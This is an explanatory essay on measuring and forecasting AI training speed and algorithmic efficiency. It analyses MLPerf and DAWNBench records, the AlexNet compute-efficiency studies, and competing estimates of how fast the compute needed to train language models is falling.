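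The 2019–20 gain came from using four times as many chips, but cluster size then stopped growing. Nvidia's 12-second entry used 3,584 H100s, slightly fewer than the 4,096 chips in Google's entry. Speed per chip rose about 2.7-fold between the two entries, four years apart, compared with 3.9-fold under Moore's law. The 12 seconds is a rounded figure, but even at 9 seconds, ResNet-50 training would have improved more slowly than Moore's law after cluster size stopped growing.

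BERT, a language model that joined the suite in 2020, is less useful for a hindcast because its later times are so short that rounding makes them imprecise. Google trained it in 0.39 minutes on 4,096 chips. By June 2024 Nvidia needed 0.1 minutes on 3,472 H100s, but a time rounded to 0.1 minutes could be anything from 3 to 9 seconds. An intermediate result from November 2023 is easier to interpret, because Nvidia reported a 1.12-fold speedup on BERT from a cluster with 1.13 times as many GPUs, so the added GPUs can account for all of the gain.

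### When training takes seconds

The H100's rated speed is far more than 2.7 times that of Google's 2020 chip, so ResNet-50 had become a poor way to measure chips. When training is split across thousands of processors, each has very little work to do between exchanges of data.

Kumar and colleagues measured communication time on Google's 4,096-chip system. As they added chips, the time spent on arithmetic kept falling, but the time needed to combine the chips' corrections to the model stayed almost constant. At full size, this communication took 22% of each training step for ResNet-50 and 27% for BERT. If arithmetic takes the other 78% of a ResNet-50 step, doubling the number of chips shortens the step to 39% + 22% = 61% of its old length, a speedup of 1.6 rather than 2. Even an unlimited number of chips could make training only about 4.5 times as fast. The minimum training time for ResNet-50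 on that network would then be about 6 seconds, ten times the extrapolated 0.6 seconds. A faster network would lower this minimum, but the forecast would then depend on networks as well as chips.

The large batches that keep a big cluster busy also increased the total computation. ResNet-50 needed 44 passes through its training images with batches of about 4,000, but 88 with the batches of 65,536 that Google used for its 29-second record. Half of the arithmetic in that run was therefore needed only because it used so many chips.

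The rules require regular tests of whether the model has reached the target, and these tests also take time. In a very fast run, they come every few seconds. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (2019) describes the resulting overhead as significant and says that it does not occur in ordinary use.

The official time leaves out start-up, which by 2020 took far longer than the training itself. Google's system needed between 2.2 and 8.3 minutes to prepare ResNet-50 and between 3.2 and 17.3 minutes to prepare BERT, depending on the software framework, and then trained each model in less than half a minute. Mattson and colleagues argue that start-up can be excluded because it is insignificant in a real training run lasting days or weeks. The exclusion is reasonable for comparing systems, but halving a record of 24 seconds would save the person running the job 12 seconds out of several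 minutes.

### How quickly software gains run out

The first entries for a new task are often easy to improve in the next round. In November 2023 Nvidia trained the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2.47 minutes on 1,024 H100s. Seven months later it took 1.4 minutes with the same number of GPUs, and most of the gain came from software. Intel doubled its speed on GPT-3 between June and November 2023 without changing its chips, partly through a one-time switch to 8-bit numbers.

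Nvidia's GPT-3 results show the usual slowdown after early gains. On a fixed number of H100s, training speed rose about 10% in the first five months and 27% in the first year. Salvator puts the total speedup at 1.3 times by November 2024, after 17 months, so the last five months added a few percent at most.

Salvator told reporters in June 2024 that software typically makes each generation of Nvidia chips 2 to 2.5 times as fast over its lifetime. A forecaster who applied that rule to the H100 on GPT-3 would have expected much more than a 1.3-fold speedup. The H100 might have reached that range eventually, but MLCommons replaced the GPT-3 task in the next round.

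Companies can also lose interest in a task before MLCommons retires it. The table compares the times in Progressive Robot's June 2024 list with the best times Nvidia reported in November 2025.

| Task | June 2024 (H100) | November 2025 (Blackwell) | Fall in GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (RetinaNet) | 0.8 min, 2,528 GPUs | 1.4 min, 512 GPUs | 2.8× |
| Graph network (R-GAT) | 1.1 min, 512 GPUs | 0.84 min, 256 GPUs | 2.6× |
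| Recommendation (DLRM) | 1 min, 128 GPUs | 0.71 min, 64 GPUs | 2.8× |
| Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B | 1.5 min, 1,024 GPUs | 0.40 min, 512 GPUs | 7.5× |

Moore's law implies a 1.6-fold improvement over those 17 months. Only the fine-tuning task beat that in training time, and RetinaNet became slower. All four tasks beat it comfortably in GPU-minutes, although part of that reduction came from using smaller clusters, which waste less time. Changes in cluster size therefore make progress in training time look too slow here, whereas they made it look too fast in 2020 and 2023.

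Fine-tuning is the only one of the four tasks that involves a large language model, and companies were putting most of their effort into generative AI. Kanter said in MLCommons' November 2025 announcement that this focus came "to some extent at the expense of other potential applications".

### Each new language task starts slower

MLCommons replaces tasks when their models become outdated. GPT-3 lasted four rounds before Llama 3.1 405B replaced it in June 2025. That November, Llama 3.1 8B replaced BERT, and Flux.1, a newer image generator, replaced Stable Diffusion after two years. A forecast of GPT-3's training time in 2026 therefore cannot be checked against official results.

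A forecaster who wants a longer series has to join different tasks. MLCommons' chart does this by starting each new task on the Moore's-law line, which is convenient for display but assumes that training improved at the Moore's-law rate before the task existed. Joining the raw times is no better, because they jump upwards when the task changes. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2025 that each new language-model benchmark begins with a longer best time than the last.

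| Task | Introduced | First best time | Later best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | July 2020 | 0.39 min | 0.1 min (June 2024) |
| GPT-3 | June 2023 | 10.9 min | 3.4 min (June 2024) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | June 2025 | 20.8 min | 7.07 min (June 2026) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | June 2026 | 2.02 min | |

The first three rows fit the finding. Companies reduced each training time over several rounds, and then a larger model undid the improvement. When GPT-3 joined the suite, Kanter said in a press release by MLCommons (2023) that the harder tasks were meant to keep the benchmarks "representative of modern machine learning". If the suite still consisted of 2018 models, the trend would be cleaner, but it would describe models that few people train.

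IEEE Spectrum's explanation is that language models have grown faster than hardware has improved. This is plausible, since Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, while the GPT-3 record improved only 3.2-fold in its best year. But the starting times are weak evidence for it, because each task's designers can lengthen or shorten them by choosing how much of a training run to include. Nvidia calculated in 2023 that the cluster that completed the GPT-3 task in 3.92 minutes would need 8 days, about 2,900 times as long, to train the model fully on 3.7 trillion tokens.

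DeepSeek-V3, which NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* lists among the new tasks for June 2026, departed from the earlier pattern. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it needs less arithmetic than Llama 3.1 405B to train on the same amount of text. CoreWeave also entered 8,192 GPUs in the first round, whereas the GPT-3 record began with 3,584 and improved 2.8-fold because the cluster tripled in size. DeepSeek-V3 is unlikely to repeat that gain unless a company sets aside some 25,000 GPUs for a benchmark, and CoreWeave's results suggest that a cluster of that size would waste much of its time on such a short task.

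## Image recognition: the compute needed to match AlexNet

MLPerf's closed division fixes the training method, so its times are a poor guide to algorithmic progress. OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020) instead fixed the accuracy a model had to reach, let the method vary and counted arithmetic operations instead of measuring time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. Theirs was the first widely used measure of algorithmic efficiency in AI training, and other researchers soon used it in forecasts.

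### Counting the arithmetic

AlexNet sorts photographs from a dataset called ImageNet into 1,000 categories. Hernandez and Brown's copy of it had a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, meaning that the right category was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They trained open-source copies of later models from scratch, mostly with the suggested settings, and noted when each one first reached AlexNet's accuracy. The compute used up to that point is:

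training compute = 3 × passes through the data × images per pass × operations per image

Training AlexNet took an estimated 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP. This is 90 passes through 1.28 million images at 0.77 billion operations per image, multiplied by 3 to allow for the backward pass. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP to match it.

| Model | Year | Passes | Billion operations per image | Gain over AlexNet |
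|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

EfficientNet's gain comes from a 22-fold reduction in passes and a 2-fold reduction in arithmetic per pass. Among the earlier records, GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet but learned in 8 passes. ShuffleNet needed 24 passes but cut the arithmetic per image 5.5-fold.

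Hernandez and Brown estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months over seven years. Moore's law gives an 11-fold gain over the same period. The two gains multiply, so matching AlexNet should have become nearly 500 times cheaper.

The 44-fold figure depends on some debatable details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its creators had stopped training then, the gain would have been 30-fold. A 30-fold gain over seven years would make the halving time less than two months longer.

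The training schedule had a larger effect. Many of the later models first reached the target at exactly the 31st pass, when the standard schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each update) tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every model except AlexNet, and this often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. A better schedule is a real algorithmic improvement, but AlexNet might have gained from one too.

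### Training time and cost in DAWNBench

DAWNBench, a competition that Stanford University launched in 2017, measured how long systems took to reach 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Entrants chose the model, training method and hardware, so their times reflect every term in the time-to-train equation. On the leaderboard kept by its organizer, Stanford DAWN, the best time fell from 10 days and 4 hours in October 2017 to 2 minutes and 38 seconds in March 2020, a speedup of about 5,600 times. Comparing entries that share a model or a chip gives a rough idea of what caused the speedup.

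| Entry | Time | Speedup | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2017: ResNet-152, 8 K80 GPUs | 10 days 4 h | | |
| Dec 2017: ResNet-152, 8 P100s | 44.5 h | 5.5× | Chips, software |
| Jan 2018: ResNet-50, 8 V100s | 14.6 h | 3.0× | Chips, smaller model |
| Feb 2019: ResNet-50, 8 V100s | 1.7 h | 8.4× | Software, training method |
| Mar 2020: ResNet-50, one Alibaba machine | 21.6 min | 4.8× | Machine, software, training method |
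| Mar 2020: ResNet-50, 16 such machines | 2.6 min | 8.2× | More machines |

Using more machines contributed about a quarter of the total, measured in doublings, a smaller share than in most MLPerf records. It was also inefficient, since 16 times as many machines gave 8.2 times the speed at nearly twice the cost. In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) found that entries spread over many processors could spend more than half their time on communication.

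The 8.4-fold gain on eight V100s is the clearest comparison in the table because the chips and the model stayed the same. But only part of it is algorithmic efficiency in Hernandez and Brown's sense. Some early entries used as little as a tenth of their chips' peak speed, according to Coleman and colleagues, so better software could cut training time a lot without reducing the number of calculations. Petrik (2018) reports in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* that a new version of Google's TensorFlow made training 1.4 times as fast on the same hardware. Nvidia claimed a fourfold gain on ResNet-50 for one of its servers in the two years after the server's 2017 launch, according to AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* (2019).

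The research group fast.ai reduced the arithmetic in early passes by training on small images first and enlarging them as training went on. In April 2018 its entry took just under 3 hours on eight V100s, a fifth of the January time. The leaderboard doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the smaller images, because fast.ai also used different software.

Hernandez and Brown note that the cost of reaching this accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, while algorithmic efficiency at the same level improved only tenfold. The tenfold gain contributed little to the fall in cost, because it came from replacing ResNet-50 with a version of EfficientNet, whereas both DAWNBench runs used ResNets, a design from 2015. Part of the saving came from a lower hourly price for Google's machine, which fell from about $6.60 in early 2018 to $4.60 that September.

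The measured fall in cost also depends on the starting entry. AI Index (2021), Stanford's annual review of AI, gives a 150-fold fall because it starts from a $1,113 entry submitted in the same month as the $2,323 one.

Some of the published training times are also unreliable. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) reports that training time fell from about three hours in October 2017 to 88 seconds in July 2019. But the best time on the leaderboard in October 2017 was ten days, and no entry took under three hours until April 2018. The 88 seconds comes from MLPerf, which measures accuracy differently. The 2021 edition gives an MLPerf record of 47 seconds for July 2020, but Google Cloud reported less than 33 seconds, so 47 seconds is probably a misreading of 0.47 minutes. Correcting it raises the gain since December 2018 from 8-fold to 13-fold.

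### A faster estimate: nine months

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed halves every nine months. They did not rerun any models. They took published results for 124 models and fitted an equation that predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year. In that equation, the logarithm of effective compute is:

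constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

A year of progress adds 0.159. The same gain from compute alone would require ln(compute) to rise by 0.159/0.154 = 1.03, or 2.8 times as much compute. The compute needed therefore falls 2.8-fold a year, halving about every eight months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave an average halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

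That interval includes 16 months, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But their estimates lead to very different forecasts. Over ten years, a 16-month halving time means a 180-fold gain, while a nine-month one means a 10,000-fold gain. The ends of the interval give gains of 28-fold and a billionfold.

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much each factor contributed to higher accuracy. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, better algorithms accounted for 65% of the improvement and more compute for 35%. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a much larger and more recent model, the shares were 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data. Better algorithms explain less of the later progress, but this does not show that they were improving more slowly, because the equation assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu say their data are too sparse to test that assumption.

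### Why the measured rate varies

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute their faster rate partly to AlexNet's low accuracy. An early model can reach a low target fairly easily with some extra compute, so later models seem to save little. A high target may be out of an early model's reach at any price, which makes the later saving look almost infinite. Their own estimates show this clearly, with accuracy measured by the model's single best guess:

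| Accuracy to reach | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

AlexNet scores about 63% on this measure. Erdil and Besiroglu's equation gives a halving time of less than eight months even at that level, so the low target can't explain why Hernandez and Brown found one of 16 months.

Their other explanation, that rerunning old models with modern software libraries makes them look better, isn't convincing either, because faster libraries save time and both studies count operations. Hernandez and Brown's copy of AlexNet did start from better initial parameters than the original, which probably reduced the number of training passes it needed and therefore reduced the measured gain. The studies also used different sets of models. With an interval as wide as 4 to 25 months, chance could account for the whole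 difference.

Hernandez and Brown themselves tested a higher target, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, and found a tenfold gain and a halving time of 17 months. But the compute figures OpenAI published for the two models differ by a factor of 23, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong, and the test only weakly supports the 16-month rate.

A low accuracy target can also make progress look faster than it is. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018) warns that developers can tune training to reach a lower accuracy sooner in ways that stop the model from ever reaching a higher one. Such a shortcut would count as an efficiency gain at the low target but be useless to anyone who wanted a more accurate model.

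Both studies leave out the cost of finding the improvements. EfficientNet came partly from architecture search, in which a computer tries out many network designs, but Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run. In DAWNBench, a design that Google found by architecture search cut the cost of a run from $58.53 to $49.30. If the search had cost $10,000, it would have paid for itself only after about 1,100 runs. The search cost hardly matters to someone who downloads the design, but a forecast of what a laboratory must spend to keep making progress should include it. Some improvements also save money by reducing the number of failed runs, which neither study counts.

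Scale-dependent improvements are harder to account for. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a tiny Vision Transformer did badly when given no more compute than an image-recognition network from 1989. But larger Vision Transformers are among the most accurate models in Erdil and Besiroglu's data. Hernandez and Brown's method largely misses these gains because matching AlexNet's accuracy takes so little compute.

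Erdil and Besiroglu used models at their published sizes, so their rate includes these gains but may depend on training runs continuing to grow. In language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gain it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more in larger training runs. If the same is true of vision, a forecast for a model of fixed size should use a halving time longer than nine months.

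### From measurement to forecast

Hernandez and Brown declined to predict whether the 16-month rate would continue, but suggested there might be an algorithmic equivalent of Moore's law. They cited evidence that software for a class of optimisation problems had doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, and acknowledged that this evidence came from the head of a company that sells such software. They said it would count as a slowdown if efficiency doubled only about every five years.

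"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" estimates that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, and says this probably understates progress on the most advanced AI. In translation, the compute needed to match an earlier system fell 61-fold in three years. The estimate also starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the advances that first made AlexNet's accuracy possible.

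OpenAI planned to track new records in public, but it last updated its list, *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), in June 2020. The newest image-recognition record on the list is EfficientNet's, from May 2019, so there is no continued official series to check the 16-month rate against.

There is good reason to doubt that the trend could have continued at AlexNet's accuracy. A halving every 16 months would have cut the compute another 50-fold by December 2026. Most of EfficientNet's 44-fold gain came from cutting the number of passes through the training images from 90 to 4, so few remain to cut. A further 50-fold cut would mean learning from about 100,000 of the 1.28 million images, each seen once, if the arithmetic per image stayed the same as EfficientNet's. Reaching 79.1% accuracy that way would require a very different kind of progress from what produced the trend.

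Forecasters have instead applied the measured rates to other models. The Bio Anchors report of 2020 drew on the 16-month figure to estimate when very capable AI would become affordable. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate of nine months per halving. It describes a further 10,000-fold improvement in algorithms as more likely than not, based partly on a rough theoretical calculation that one leading ImageNet model could have been trained with ten billion times less compute. A 10,000-fold gain takes ten years at nine months per halving, but 28 years at 25 months, the slow end of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

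*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still used the nine-month figure as one of four inputs to a model of future AI progress. The fixed-performance method is used more widely than the figure itself. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, looks for newer models that match the general capability of older ones with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports that estimates of efficiency gains for AI capabilities now range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, compared with the 1.7-fold a year implied by Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time.

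## Language models: the compute needed to reach a fixed performance

Researchers have estimated that the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Most of these estimates compare released models that differ in size, data and methods. Controlled experiments on small models show much slower progress, and suggest that most of the measured gain comes from better training data and from changes that help mainly in large training runs.

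### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a language model's loss (its prediction error) from the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (not accelerators) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better algorithms act as if N and D grew by a fixed percentage every year:

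L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b measure how fast the two error terms shrink over time.

A halving time follows directly. Training on half as much data multiplies the last term by 2^β, while T years of progress multiply it by e^(−bT). The two cancel when T = (β/b) × ln 2, so that is how long it takes for the data requirement to halve. The halving time for parameters is (α/a) × ln 2. Compute is about 6ND, so the two rates add:

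1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data)

If the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the data every 12, for example, the compute would halve every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 models that researchers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They had enough information to use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. Using their preferred equation, one of about 90 they tried, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

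The interval is wide partly because newer models usually had both better algorithms and more compute, so it is hard to tell which of the two lowered the loss. When Ho and colleagues left out all the Transformers, the central estimate hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean algorithms were getting worse.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. They warned that their equation assumes the same gain for small and large training runs, and that it cannot separate better data from better use of the same data.

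*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses test scores instead of loss. A single benchmark soon becomes too easy to be informative, so the study puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, on which a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. It then assumes that:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the study compares models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models of one generation share a training method. The average k is 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed performance fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

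That result depends heavily on k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone implies that the compute needed falls 4-fold a year, while estimating it from Llama 3.1 alone implies a 20-fold fall. The equation attributes more of the observed improvement to algorithms when extra compute has a smaller benefit. The three Llama generations include only 12 models, all from one company.

### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

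Researchers can also estimate the rate without a scaling law. They pick a level of capability, plot the smallest amount of compute anyone has used to reach it by each date, and measure how steeply the line falls. If the smallest amount was 10^24 FLOP one January and 10^23 FLOP the next, the rate is tenfold a year.

In 2025, Scher fitted trend lines to the compute needed to reach each of a range of capability levels, using models released since 2023. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines fell nearly 60-fold a year. According to an essay that Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026, Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

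Each line is based on only a few models, so one unusual release can produce an absurd rate. Ho's essay gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, over a year. More likely, Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its capability.

This method also measures something slightly different from the scaling law. It shows how fast developers can catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. They know it is possible, they may know how it was done, and they can sometimes train on the first model's output. A developer trying to build the most capable model has none of these advantages. The catch-up rate is the right one for forecasting how much compute someone would need to match today's best model in two years, but it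 would probably be too optimistic for forecasting the next frontier model.

The table gives the main results. It includes another statistical model, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which Ho's essay lists.

| Estimate | Method | Fall in compute per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with a time term | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
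| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | Capability against compute | 6× | 2× to 50× across model families |
| The same study | Cheapest models | 10× | 2× to 400× across capability levels |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest models | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (80%, around a guess of 20×) |
| Ho's essay, February 2026 | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The interval in the first row is wider than the one in the 2024 study because Epoch AI recalculated it with updated data.

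Ho's guess of 10-fold is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training, the stages after the main training run that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. The 2024 estimate excludes these stages, and the other studies include only some of their gains. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training, so nobody has a reliable trend for it. Ho's essay cites an estimate that training early reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, which is done in post-training, improved their results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a 10-fold increase in training compute would have.

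The essay also makes a simpler comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, and GPT-3, from 2020. The two models used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Combined with the scores of other GPT models, this suggests that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance has fallen 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

A forecast depends heavily on which of these rates it uses. Suppose a training run takes 90 days today and the hardware stays the same. In two years, a run that reaches the same performance would take 10 days if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, and 22 hours if it falls 10-fold a year. At the two ends of Ho's 80% interval, it would take 22 days or 52 minutes.

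### When better laboratories choose different amounts of compute

The 2024 equation assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this assumption is false and can bias the result in either direction. Developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, so differences in compute between models partly reflect differences in algorithms.

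A made-up example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose ten times as much compute always adds 10 points to a model's score and a year of progress adds 5. A year of progress is then equivalent to using 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much compute. Lab A's methods are always 5 points better than Lab B's, so Lab A stays competitive using a tenth of Lab B's compute. Both labs use ten times as much compute in the second year as in the first.

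| | Lab A's compute | Lab A's score | Lab B's compute | Lab B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10^24 FLOP | 45 | 10^25 FLOP | 50 |
| Year 2 | 10^25 FLOP | 60 | 10^26 FLOP | 65 |

A researcher who assumes that both labs have the same algorithms will conclude from either row that ten times the compute adds only 5 points. Each lab improved by 15 points between the years, so compute seems to explain 5 of them and algorithms the other 10. At 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, those 10 points are equivalent to a 100-fold increase. The researcher would therefore report that efficiency improves 100-fold a year, when the true figure is 3.2-fold.

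Suppose instead that Lab A, with the better methods, also has ten times the compute. It scores 55 and then 70, while Lab B scores 40 and then 55. Ten times the compute now seems to add 15 points, which accounts for the whole improvement between the years, so the researcher finds no algorithmic progress.

Whitfill thinks developers with better algorithms could plausibly use either larger or smaller datasets. Companies with the most resources may also have the best engineers, but a company with better algorithms may not need to spend as much on scale. In simulations using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, Whitfill set the true growth in data efficiency to 45% a year. The estimated growth was 16.5% when better algorithms went with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with smaller ones (−0.5). These estimates depend strongly on how much Whitfill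 assumed algorithms vary between developers.

There is some evidence that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Controlled experiments put β, the exponent for the benefit of more data, at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The rate of progress in data efficiency is b/β, so if β is 0.37 and everything else stays the same, the estimated rate is about nine times too high. Applying the same correction to compute as a whole would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. But Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data.

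Ho's later essay calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still defends a rate of several-fold a year, because different methods all give high rates. Most of these methods share the problem, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The best counterevidence comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which measures the benefit of compute within families of models that share a training method. This removes the bias in the slope k, and the study still finds a 6-fold fall a year. However, its estimate of k uses only 12 models, so the result is not conclusive. Whitfill suggests either running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding cases where something unrelated to the quality of the algorithms changed how much compute developers used.

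### Training old and new designs side by side

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT replaced modern components of a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Moving the rescaling of the network's internal signals back to its older position had the largest effect, multiplying the compute needed by 1.87. An older way of encoding word order multiplied it by 1.44, an older activation function (the simple calculation each artificial neuron applies to its input) by 1.17, and older learning-rate schedules by less than 1.05.

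If the separate results are multiplied together, a Transformer with four of its components in their older form should need about 3.5 times as much compute. When Gundlach and colleagues trained that model, it needed only 1.33 times as much. A likely reason is that designers choose components to suit each other, so an old component hurts performance more in a new design than it did in the old one. This suggests that forecasters who multiply the gains reported for individual inventions, as they often do, can get a total that is far too high.

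Gundlach and colleagues tested some changes individually and estimated the effects of others from other studies. Together, all these changes gave a gain of less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study. They therefore tested whether some gains grow with the size of the training run. They trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters on web text, along with LSTMs, the design that dominated language modelling before the Transformer appeared in 2017. These models are tiny, and the final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 GPUs.

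The Transformer's saving over the LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A revised version of the paper gives the fitted curves, in which C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with compute C. This grows as C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, so the Transformer's compute saving grows as C^0.39 and doubles with each roughly sixfold increase in C. At 10^23 FLOP, the curves imply a saving of roughly 8,000-fold.

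The other strongly scale-dependent improvement was a change in how developers divided compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow about equally, a result known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the 2020 advice wasted almost no compute at 10^18 FLOP and about a fifth of it at 10^20, but at 2 × 10^23 training took about nine times as much compute as necessary. Developers could avoid this waste without changing the network's design.

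In the first version of the paper, these gains add up as follows for a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which the paper uses as the frontier in 2025:

| Change | Saving |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 846× |
| Chinchilla scaling | Nearly 10× |
| All other changes, including mixture-of-experts models | About 2.5× |
| Total | 21,400× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows account for 91% of the total. The 2024 study had estimated the gain from the Transformer at only 7.2-fold (95% interval 3.3 to 46), because in its equation the Transformer's advantage was nearly the same at every scale.

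### One history, several rates

If the compute saving grows with the size of the training run, the same inventions produce a different rate of progress at each size. The table spreads the gains reported in the paper's first version over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023.

| Size of training run | Saving over an LSTM | Average per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6.3× | 1.18× | 50 months |
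| 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26× | 1.34× | 28 months |
| Frontier of 2023 | 6,930× | 2.23× | 10 months |

The decade of research before 2023 helped a lot with training large models but little with training very small ones. The trend fitted to large models would therefore have been a bad forecast for small ones.

The measured rate also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger models of the same design, a mixture-of-experts Transformer. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs of equal performance grows by about 63% a year. They are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so progress against that baseline is zero. Both measurements are correct, but the developer has not invented anything, and the compute needed to train any given model has not changed.

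This is the paper's most important result for forecasts of faster training. A forecaster who uses the 63% to predict how much compute it will take to train today's model in the future will be wrong, because that model already has the full benefit of the Transformer at its scale. The 63% can still help forecast how far ahead of an LSTM next year's model will be, but only if that model is larger than today's. If training compute stopped growing, this part of measured progress would stop too. It would also stop if AI systems took over AI research without more compute for training, unless they found improvements of a different kind.

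### How far the experiments can be extrapolated

The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17. Extending the curves to 10^23 therefore means assuming they remain straight on a logarithmic scale for another five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI raises this objection and adds that scale dependence might itself change with scale. Nobody has trained an LSTM with anywhere near 10^23 FLOP, so the result can't be checked against a real training run.

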